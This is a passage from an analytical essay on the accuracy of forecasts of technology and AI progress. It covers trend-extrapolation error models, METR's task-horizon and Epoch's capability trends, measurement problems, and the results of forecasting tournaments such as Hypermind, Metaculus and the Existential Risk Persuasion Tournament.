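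All these audits suggest that computing is easier to forecast than other technologies. In the study by Fye and colleagues, forecasts about computers and autonomous machines did better than others, though the researchers could not explain the difference from their data. Kott and Perconti found that accuracy differed strongly between information technologies and those meant for physical effects. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel rated 100 innovations that a 1967 book had called "very likely" by the end of the century. According to Kott and Perconti, the panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80% correct in computers and communication. Perhaps computing is easier to predict because its measured trends have been unusually steady. Testing this explanation requires examining the trends themselves.

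### How the error of an extrapolation grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how much error to expect from a forecast that only extends the recent trend. They used the logarithm of a technology's unit cost, because costs that fall by a steady percentage each year then follow a straight line.

Their model treats the log of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount *μ*, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent, so a shortage that raises the price this year also raises the starting point for next year. Many earlier researchers treated such deviations as temporary and assumed the price would always return to a fixed line, which makes distant forecasts look more reliable than they are.

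After *t* years, the log of the cost will be its present value, plus *μt*, plus the sum of *t* new shocks. The forecaster doesn't know *μ*. She estimates it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes, and her forecast is the present value plus *t* times that estimate. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

error = *t* × (*μ* − estimated *μ*) + (sum of *t* future shocks)

The future shocks are independent and each has variance *K*², so together they contribute *tK*². The estimated drift is an average of *m* changes, so its variance is *K*²/*m*, and multiplying the mistake by *t* multiplies its variance by *t*². Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two variances add up:

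error variance = *K*² (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

For a forecaster who uses the last five yearly changes:

| Horizon | Variance from future shocks | Variance from the misjudged slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 *K*² | 0.2 *K*² | 1.10 *K* |
| 2 years | 2.0 *K*² | 0.8 *K*² | 1.67 *K* |
| 5 years | 5.0 *K*² | 5.0 *K*² | 3.16 *K* |

At one or two years, most of the error comes from future shocks, which more historical data would not help predict. Even a forecaster who knew the true drift would have a standard error of 1.41 *K* at two years. Error in the estimated drift matters much more at five years, where it accounts for half the variance.

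The same reasoning shows when extrapolation should beat the no-change forecast. Predicting no change avoids the slope error but misses the drift entirely, so the expected squared error is *K*²*t* + *μ*²*t*². Extrapolation does better at any horizon if *μ*² is larger than *K*²/*m*. With five yearly changes, the drift has to be more than about 0.45 *K*. Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar panels are a drift of 0.10 a year and a *K* of 0.15, so the trend is worth using, but at two years it removes only about a quarter of the no-change forecast's expected squared error. For transistors, with a drift of 0.50 and a *K* of 0.24, it removes about 86%. For primary aluminium (0.02 and 0.08), the no-change forecast has the smaller expected error. In a field that moves as fast as transistors did, beating the no-change forecast is little evidence of forecasting skill.

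### The backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested whether real prices behave like this using records of 53 technologies. For each year in the records, they used only the five most recent yearly changes to forecast every later year with data, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model allows.

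That gap remains after correcting for the uncertainty in estimating *K*. With only five yearly changes, the estimate of *K* is so rough that the average squared error, measured in units of the estimated *K*², should be twice the value in the formula. The correction factor is (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which falls quickly toward 1 with more data. A forecaster who has five yearly changes and uses the table above without this correction will be overconfident, even apart from the gap.

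Farmer and Lafond attribute the remaining gap to correlated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually fast or slow progress makes another like it more likely. They added a single correlation parameter to the model, the same for all technologies, and set it at 0.63. With that value, the standard error hardly changes at one year, but it rises from 1.67 *K* to 1.98 *K* at two years and from 3.16 *K* to 4.04 *K* at five. The model then fits the errors well across the 20 years, though the observed errors at one and two years are slightly above the predicted ones, within the range of chance. But they chose 0.63 because it best matched these same errors. When they estimated the parameter from the price records instead, they got 0.25, which is too low to account for the errors, so something other than correlated shocks may be adding to them.

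For horizons up to 11 years, the tests detected no bias towards expecting too much or too little progress. At longer horizons, progress tended to be slower than the extrapolation. Forecasts also improved with more historical data, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window reported in detail. This is what one would expect if rates of progress were fairly stable.

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, whose price had been falling by about 10% a year. Using all 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, they estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The same formula gives about a 22% chance that panels would cost at least as much after two years. The chance is higher over two years because the downward trend has less time to outweigh random price changes.

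Experience curves, also called Wright's law, relate cost to the total number of units ever produced rather than to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts from experience curves with forecasts that extend a trend over time, and finds that in the vast majority of cases their errors have the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either forecast is right.

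The sample favours extrapolation in one way, because Farmer and Lafond kept only the 53 of 66 price records that showed a statistically significant improvement over the whole record. They dropped the other 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting in 1970 could not have seen the whole record, and so would not have known to leave nuclear power out. The backtest therefore measures how well trends continue in technologies, mostly industrial chemicals, that turned out to be improving. But the experts did badly on nuclear power too. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

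Farmer and Lafond's most useful finding for AI may be that technologies that improve faster also tend to have noisier progress. Across the 53 records, the noise *K* was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, and this linear relationship accounts for 87% of the variation in *K*. They knew of no prior reason to expect it. If it holds more widely, forecasts for a technology that is improving very fast should have very large errors in both directions.

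### METR's task horizon

No unit cost measures what AI systems can do, so forecasters have had to extrapolate another quantity. The most widely used is the task horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR assembles tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. The tasks take them from a few seconds to many hours. METR then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and records which attempts succeed. Systems usually do well on tasks that are quick for humans and badly on long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the time people take. The 50% task horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires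 more reliable success.

A system's horizon is a measure of task difficulty, expressed as the time people need to do the tasks. A system with a one-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for an hour, and it will fail at some tasks that take people ten minutes. The measure applies only to work that resembles METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a way to check the result.

METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, lists a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. The same METR publication gives a much faster rate for models since 2024, with a doubling every 89 days. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, makes it possible to compare the two rates with a measured value:

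| | Doublings in 346 days | Horizon on 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 0 | 1 hour |
| Doubling every 207 days (about seven months) | 1.67 | about 3.2 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 3.89 | about 15 hours |
| Measured, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.58 | 11 hours 59 minutes |

The long-run trend was too low by a factor of nearly four, and the faster one was too high by about a quarter. Nobody could have used the faster trend's 89-day rate in February 2025, because METR fitted it to data that included models from late 2025. The 15 hours in the table therefore partly describes the year it appears to predict, and only the 207-day row comes close to a true backtest.

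Farmer and Lafond's results provide a rough test of whether the slope changed or the miss was an ordinary large error. A doubling every 207 days is a drift of 1.22 a year in natural logarithms. If the task horizon were as noisy as their line for costs implies, its *K* would be about 0.95, and a forecast 346 days ahead, based on five yearly changes, would have a standard error of about 1.0, or a factor of 2.7 in either direction. The actual miss was 1.3 standard errors, which is unremarkable. However, this calculation extends their line well past the fastest technology in their sample (DNA sequencing, at 0.84 a year) and applies it to something that is not a cost. If the real noise were a third as large, the same miss would be about four standard errors, and a change of slope would be the obvious explanation. One year of data on one model is not enough to determine whether the slope changed.

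The choice of slope matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Over two years, a 207-day doubling multiplies the horizon by about 12 and an 89-day doubling by about 295. The 2026 table also includes METR's fits of a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Using the longest history was the best policy for Farmer and Lafond's chemicals and transistors, but this works only while the underlying rate is stable. In this case it gave the worse forecast. Expert panels and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra faced the same choice when they forecast the horizon.

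The measured values have changed too. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) reported a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress, so a forecaster who used the January table could have started with an error of that size.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR puts Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. METR estimates the task length at which a system fails half the time, so it needs enough tasks that the system fails. When the system succeeds at nearly every task in the set, the fitted success curve crosses 50% beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

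Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would pass 16 hours by mid-March at the faster rate and by early May at the slower one. After early May, both rates would give the same observable result, "more than 16 hours", so we could no longer tell which was right.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, tries to avoid the ceiling on any single benchmark's scores by combining many benchmarks into one number. Its Capabilities Index comes from a statistical model in which every AI system has an ability and every benchmark has a difficulty. A system's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from published scores. When easy benchmarks saturate, harder ones can extend the scale, as long as enough systems have taken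 both.

The best score on the index was 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. The best score has therefore followed close to a straight line since 2024.

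A forecaster who added 15 points a year to GPT-5's score in August 2025 would have predicted 166 for September 2026, a miss of one point. That is much more accurate than either METR trend, but it relies partly on hindsight. Epoch estimated the 15-point rate from data up to December 2025, and the forecaster would have had to know that the pace had changed in 2024. If she had instead drawn a line from GPT-4 to GPT-5, with a slope of about 10 points a year, she would have predicted 161, which is too low by six points, or about a third of the actual gain.

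The index and the task horizon both rose faster from 2024 onwards, so the speed-up is probably not a quirk of METR's tasks. The task horizon is easier to interpret, though. An increase from one hour to twelve gives at least a rough idea of which jobs someone might hand to a machine. Seventeen points on the Epoch index mean nothing to a person who does not know the benchmarks behind it, and a forecaster who predicts the index perfectly still has to work out what a system with that score can do. The index is steady partly because it is an average, so a sudden jump on one kind of task has little effect on the total, even when that jump is in the ability someone is worried about.

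### When the scale changes under the trend

Price trends track a unit that stays much the same, although Farmer and Lafond point out that even a 1980 television is hardly the same product as a 1950 one. AI researchers change their units much more often. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) planned to forecast AI milestones from public data, but the data could not support the forecast, so he audited them instead. His sample, frozen on 12 August 2026, contains 62 AI systems that he selected for the purpose.

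In one test, Costa compares the older and newer versions of METR's measure on the seven systems that have values on both. He finds that one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.21 doublings on the new one (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). It would correspond to exactly one if the revision had changed every horizon by the same percentage. If this estimate is right, a horizon that doubled every 120 days on the old version would double about every 100 days on the new one, even though the systems were the same. A chart that joined old values to new ones would then show an acceleration caused by the revision. The estimate is shaky because it uses only seven systems, and Costa calculates that it would take about 31 to detect a distortion of 10% reliably.

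Scores with a maximum pose a different problem. In the earlier example, a benchmark's best score rose from 20% to 40% in a year. Two years later it would reach 80% or about 66%, depending on how the forecaster extends the trend, or 83% on the S-shaped curve that Epoch uses. The straight line that gives 80% must eventually be wrong, because it reaches 100% in the third year and 120% in the fourth. But the other two curves fit the known scores equally well, and their two-year forecasts already differ by 17 points.

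Costa shows that the choice of scale also affects how progress on an old test converts to progress on its replacement. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with more answer options. For six systems that took both, one unit of progress on MMLU corresponds to about one unit on MMLU-Pro if both scores first go through an S-shaped transformation, 1.3 units if they are left as percentages, and nearly 2 if they are converted to logarithms. A forecaster who continues an old trend on a new test has to pick one of these scales, and six systems are too few to show which is right.

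A lack of public data limits forecasts from causes, such as the computing used to train a system. These forecasts might otherwise seem better, since companies order their chips well ahead, but they require systems for which both the computing and the resulting ability are public. Costa's sample has only seven. METR's horizons exist for 26 of the systems, all closed, meaning the developer does not release the trained model for others to run. Estimates of training computing exist for all 35 open systems but are missing for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed release from 2026 that he selected. The data are scarcest for the newest and most capable systems, which matter most for forecasting the next year.

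Costa also counted the sources of the 71 quantitative findings in his record and found that 52 come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. Those findings share the same tasks, human timings and curve-fitting, so a flaw in any of these affects all 52, as the correction of March 2026 showed. His sample doesn't cover every evaluation, and he built it partly around METR's data, so METR's share across all AI evaluation must be lower. But nobody else has a comparable series for checking the trend that most forecasters extrapolate.

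Costa recommends that forecasters specify the version of the test, the set-up in which the system takes it, and the rule for converting scores if the test changes for every dated forecast. For a 24-month question about a fast-moving measure, it would also help to specify what happens if the measure reaches its limit. Someone who predicted in early 2025 that the task horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026 can reasonably claim to have been right, but METR's current tasks can't be used to score a prediction of 40 hours.

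## Forecasting tournaments on AI whose questions have resolved

Extending a trend takes no further judgement once someone has chosen the data series and the slope. A person can also read new papers, question a suspicious benchmark score, or learn that a company is about to release a model. Forecasting tournaments test whether this extra information and judgement improve forecasts. The organisers write questions with fixed resolution rules and collect probabilities from many people. Once the answers are known, they score the forecasts and pay or rank the forecasters by their scores.

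Much of the reputation of forecasting tournaments comes from one that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Sarma and colleagues cite it as evidence that keeping score can identify people who forecast much better than simple baselines. *Superforecasters* are generalists who have done this, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Rose Hadshar warns that evidence of their accuracy on technical subjects such as AI is limited. A natural comparison is with *domain experts*, whom organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject rather than for a forecasting record.

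### The Hypermind contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, and his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. Entrants had until the end of September to predict the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payments for the later dates.

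MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the system has to produce an answer instead of picking one from a list. The best AI score at the time was 6.9%, while a few computer science students had scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge test described earlier. Of the other two benchmarks, one tests whether a system can recognize small photographs altered slightly to fool it, and the other tests whether it can identify what people are doing in short videos.

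| Benchmark | Crowd's forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Short videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Altered photographs | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The crowd was forecasting only nine or ten months ahead, yet it had put almost no probability on MATH and MMLU scores as high as those achieved. The two image results were also away from the centre of its distribution, but it had considered them possible. It overestimated progress on resisting deliberately altered pictures.

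The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved, by all accounts a coincidence. Until then the best score had stayed at about 7%. The crowd's forecast of 12.7% was therefore almost 38 points too low. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high, and a forecast of no change would have beaten it.

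When a benchmark improves in jumps, the score on a fixed date depends heavily on whether a particular paper has come out by then. Suppose a forecaster in September 2021 saw a one-in-five chance of a breakthrough that would raise the score to 50% before the deadline, and otherwise expected about 8%. Her forecast would have two peaks, one near 8% and one near 50%. Its average would be 16.4%, a score she thought almost certain not to occur, so someone who saw only the average would misunderstand what she believed.

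The crowd expected MATH scores to reach about 52% in June 2025, so the result would have been three years early even if it had come a day later. Questions about *when* a score will pass a threshold depend much less on whether a result arrives just before or just after a deadline. The crowd's forecast for 2025 was also far too low. By then, the best systems were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem selection from MATH.

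Hypermind's software may be partly to blame, because it limited how wide a distribution an entrant could draw. One experienced entrant complained about this in his notes while forecasting MMLU. He later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he had been free to draw it as he liked. For MATH, he thought it 90% likely that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. He made both estimates after the results were known, but the one for MATH does little to excuse his forecast.

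A separate forecast provides a better check. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH score in 2026 using a tool that accepted any shape of distribution. They gave roughly a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026. They did not state a figure for 2022, but the chance they would have given to 50% four years earlier must have been much smaller. Low pay and a clumsy interface do not explain that miss.

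Steinhardt thought AI researchers would not have done better. He had been surprised that the crowd expected more than 50% by 2025, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do. This evidence is anecdotal, and no group of researchers had written down forecasts for June 2022 that could be scored.

### The second year, with more crowds

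Several groups recorded forecasts for the following years. Metaculus opened its own versions of the MATH and MMLU questions in 2022, and warned entrants in the text of *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* that the 2022 result had been significantly outside Hypermind's forecast intervals. The rules allowed private models if the developer reported the score, but excluded models trained specifically on the test's data.

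On 30 June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, both from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd had considered both results quite likely. So had Steinhardt. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* recounts that he registered his own forecasts that month after a one-hour exercise with his research group. Hypermind's entrants could forecast until mid-August, so they had more information. Their MATH forecast was good, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range.

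Steinhardt ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts, and two benchmarks on one date provide little evidence for a ranking. The comparison with the Persuasion Tournament was also indirect. Its participants had forecast scores for 2024, which was not over, so Steinhardt used the Metaculus crowd's 2023 forecasts for 2024 in place of the actual results. The crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. All four chances would have been about 5% if the tournament forecasts had matched the crowd's.

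Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts until a question closes, and its final forecasts for MATH showed the opposite error: they were slightly too high. According to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the crowd's final median was 76.3%, with a middle half from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result was 69.6%. Here too, the result depended on the exact rule. The paper that reported 69.6% also described a method that did about 10% better, but the rule excluded it because of its training data. With that method allowed, the score would have been in the high 70s, close to the crowd's median. A few weeks after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could write and run programs. The designers of the original contest had ruled out calculators, but not every version of the question included that restriction.

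On the knowledge test, the crowd's final median in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* was 86.6%, almost exactly right. But OpenAI had already announced GPT-4 and its score in March, so the forecast required little foresight. A final forecast on Metaculus may come just days before the question resolves, so any claim that it succeeded should include the date it was made.

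Some insiders already knew the answer to the one-year MMLU question. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the Persuasion Tournament later wrote that he had skipped the MMLU questions because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. In reply, one person favoured using such knowledge to make forecasts more accurate, while another strongly disagreed, arguing that people must not trade on what they learn in confidence.

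### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest of these tournaments tested whether people who disagreed about dangers to humanity could persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran it between June and October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the participants did not agree.

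For questions about 2024 and 2030, the Institute promised to pay prizes for accuracy after those years. Later dates were too far away to wait for the answers, so participants earned more on those questions by correctly predicting what the other participants would say. There were also prizes for good written reasons. This section considers only the questions that have resolved, which were 38 of the 172 by the middle of 2025.

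Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022. A question about the end of 2024 therefore had a horizon of 26 months, a little beyond the one to two years of most interest, and the result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, came after almost 33. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

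| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the other group did, but both groups put most of their probability on slower progress. The difference between the columns is more informative than the probabilities in either one, because the probability of a benchmark result depends partly on how wide a range of scores counts as that result.

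Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. Factories and pipelines take years to build, so a forecaster who treats an announced plant as a working one will be far too optimistic.

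Domain experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. This near tie seems to have come from opposite strengths, with domain experts more accurate on AI and superforecasters more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI results therefore deserve more weight than the overall tie when choosing whom to ask about next year's AI systems.

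Participants did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile in the tournament. However, the typical participant did not beat either a forecast of no change or an extrapolation of the trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to move a typical participant to about the 84th percentile. But there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

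The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the simple methods did so well because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or quantities that change slowly. The comparison would be more informative on the AI questions alone, where the no-change forecast was certainly wrong, but there were few of them. A person's total score in a mixed tournament is therefore very weak evidence of their ability to foresee a technical advance. The Institute also found no relation between accuracy on the 38 questions and people's views on long-run risks.

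### Sixty-nine questions on Metaculus

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament, with prize money, on AI benchmarks, investment, hardware and the volume of research. The last three may matter more to a planner than benchmarks do. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had clear answers. An analyst at Open Philanthropy examined those 69 and published the results as his own views, warning that nobody had thoroughly checked them.

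To look for bias, he asked where each result fell in the crowd's distribution. If a crowd has no bias, results should fall above and below the middle equally often and spread evenly over the percentiles. Taken together, the 69 results did. By category the picture changed:

- On **benchmarks**, the crowd expected too little progress.
- On **computing**, such as the calculations per dollar of the best graphics chips, it expected too much.
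- On **publications**, meaning counts of new papers in parts of machine learning, it also expected too much.
- On **economic indicators**, such as the market value of technology companies, it expected slightly too much, but chance could account for that.

The difference between benchmarks and the other categories was statistically significant, though less clearly so for economic indicators. The analyst doubted this meant that AI systems improve faster than people expect while their effects arrive more slowly, because some of the measures have little to do with AI. The list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, for example, consists largely of machines that run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. Six-month counts of papers depend on when conferences are held. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after it, when companies had hardly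 begun to sell such systems to the public.

Accuracy was poor. On Metaculus' log score, higher is better, and spreading probability evenly over the allowed range earns zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all questions of this type on the site. About 30% of the forecasts were worse than an even spread. AI questions may be harder, or the forecasters may have put less work into them. The average was 1.77 on an earlier set of AI questions from 2019 and 2020, for which Metaculus recruited top forecasters and AI safety experts, but only 11 of the resolved questions in that set were of this type.

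The analyst also compared accuracy at different horizons, from less than a year to about two years, and found no difference. This is compatible with the earlier finding that errors grow with the horizon, because a forecaster who draws a suitably wider interval for a more distant date can keep much of her score even though her central estimate misses by more. The study also had too few questions to show that forecasting two years ahead is as easy as forecasting one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit was a day, the score could have fallen by about 0.7 for each extra year, enough to reduce the average score to zero.

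Having more forecasters did not help either, at least within the range the analyst could observe, 25 to 100 people per question. Most of the benefit of averaging presumably comes from the first few dozen forecasters.

### Why they missed

Sempere suspected that practice on short-range questions teaches people to expect slow change. The Persuasion Tournament's results fit this suspicion well. Superforecasters expected less change than domain experts on all four AI outcomes and both climate outcomes, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. A general habit of expecting slow change would produce this pattern, whereas better knowledge of one field would not.

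But most participants, including domain experts, assumed little growth in spending on large AI training runs. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of this spending with estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch's range for yearly growth was 34% to 91%. Superforecasters implied 6% to 11% and experts 6% to 20%, though this group of experts included many from other fields. Spending takes more than six years to double at 11% a year, but less than two and a half at 34%. Neither the forecasts nor Epoch's estimates are resolved outcomes.

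A habit of predicting little change cannot explain the Hypermind miss on MATH. That crowd expected the score almost to double in ten months and to grow more than sevenfold in four years, and Steinhardt thought its forecast was bold. The Metaculus crowd expected too much change in chips and papers. Superforecasters are not always the cautious ones, either. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median date for AI systems beating a superforecaster benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. They expected the fastest progress of the three groups in forecasting, the one subject where they are the domain experts. The dates come from *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Its publisher, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in how people read the result. The dates are also predictions that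 have not yet proved correct.

The later misses occurred partly because some forecasters did not know about a recent result. In the early stage of the Persuasion Tournament, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%. Minerva had just scored 50.3%. Some superforecasters had evidently not heard about Minerva, or had run out of time to revise, and so started from a score of about 7%, a pure starting-point error. Domain experts, who were more likely to have seen the Minerva paper in its first weeks, did not make this mistake. By the final stage the superforecasters had raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Minerva as a warning against underestimating progress.

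Hypermind's entrants made a subtler version of the same error in the summer of 2022. Their median forecast for the MMLU score a year later was 72.5%, but Steinhardt had worked out that combining two techniques that were already public would give about 74%. The entrants were in effect predicting that nobody would combine them within the year, although anyone with enough computing power could already have done so. One participant suspected that less informed entrants stayed close to the current score because the platform displayed it.

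Nobody outside Google could have read about Minerva in September 2021, but outsiders could have known that scores on new benchmarks sometimes rise very fast. On LAMBADA, a test in which a system has to guess the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. That is very close to what happened on MATH. However, someone picked out this example after the MATH result, and a fair estimate would need all the benchmarks that started near 7%, including those that stayed there. A forecaster who had done that count would probably not have predicted 50%, but she would have had a good reason to give it more than the very small probability it got.

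So the intervals were too narrow, at least on MATH. Open Philanthropy's data show the same problem on a wider range of questions. When the Metaculus crowd was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, results would fall in the 10th-to-50th band four times as often as below it. The analyst checked the ten largest misses and found none caused by a paper on the last day, so the last-day paper on MATH was exceptional. Overconfidence may be less of a problem on yes-or-no questions, since the earlier Metaculus set of 23 showed very weak signs of underconfidence.

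A forecaster who widens her intervals scores worse whenever the result is ordinary, because she has put less probability on it. The practical fix is to leave the centre of the forecast alone and add a small second peak or a long upper tail, but Hypermind's software did not allow this.

### How many surprises were there?

MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, so their scores tend to rise together when a developer releases a better general model. A forecaster who underestimates that model will miss on all three, which makes the results closer to one surprise than to three independent ones.

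How strongly the Persuasion Tournament's four AI outcomes favor one group over another depends on how closely the outcomes were related. If they were independent, the probability each group gave to the whole set is the product of its four probabilities. The domain experts' product is about 65 times the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. If the four outcomes were really a single event, the ratio would be between 2 and 4, which a lucky guess could produce. The right ratio is presumably in between, but nobody has enough data to estimate it.

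The Olympiad question also skews the results, because it asked for the year in which an AI system would win gold and so could resolve by mid-2025 only if the event came early. Had no system succeeded, the question would still be open and would not count among the 38. An early count of such questions therefore contains too many advances that came sooner than people expected. The three benchmark questions avoid this bias because they would have resolved whatever the score was. For those three alone, the ratio of the products is about 17.

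There is a standard formula for how much correlated questions are worth. If *n* questions have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, their average is as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, four questions are worth 1.6. With a correlation of 0.1, Open Philanthropy's 69 would be worth about 9.

The tournaments also overlap. Hypermind, Samotsvety, Metaculus and the Persuasion Tournament all asked about MATH, and all except Samotsvety asked about MMLU. Much of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI therefore comes from two tests during the few years in which language models improved from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and its successors, so counting each crowd's miss separately overstates how often forecasters have underestimated AI. The misses are good evidence that most forecasters underestimated that improvement,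 but much weaker evidence that they will underestimate the next one. The Metaculus crowd had already slightly overestimated progress on MATH by 2023.

Sarma and colleagues call for frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. By the formula, at a correlation of 0.5, language-model benchmarks from the same year can give no more information than two independent questions, however many are included. Repeating the tournament every year would add more information, as would asking about robots, chip prices and company revenue alongside test scores.

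## Surveys and expert panels on AI progress over the following year

At the end of 2024, people who follow AI closely were arguing about whether progress had stalled. The website AI Digest asked them for numerical forecasts. According to its *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and asked about values at the end of 2025, a forecast horizon of about a year. Half of the survey concerned benchmarks, and the rest concerned the dangers OpenAI would report in its models, the revenue of AI companies, and how many Americans would worry about technology. The same people answered both halves at the same time, so their accuracy on capabilities can be compared directly with their accuracy on impacts.

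### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results in early 2026, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They already expected fast progress, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how well AI researchers in general would have done.

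| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
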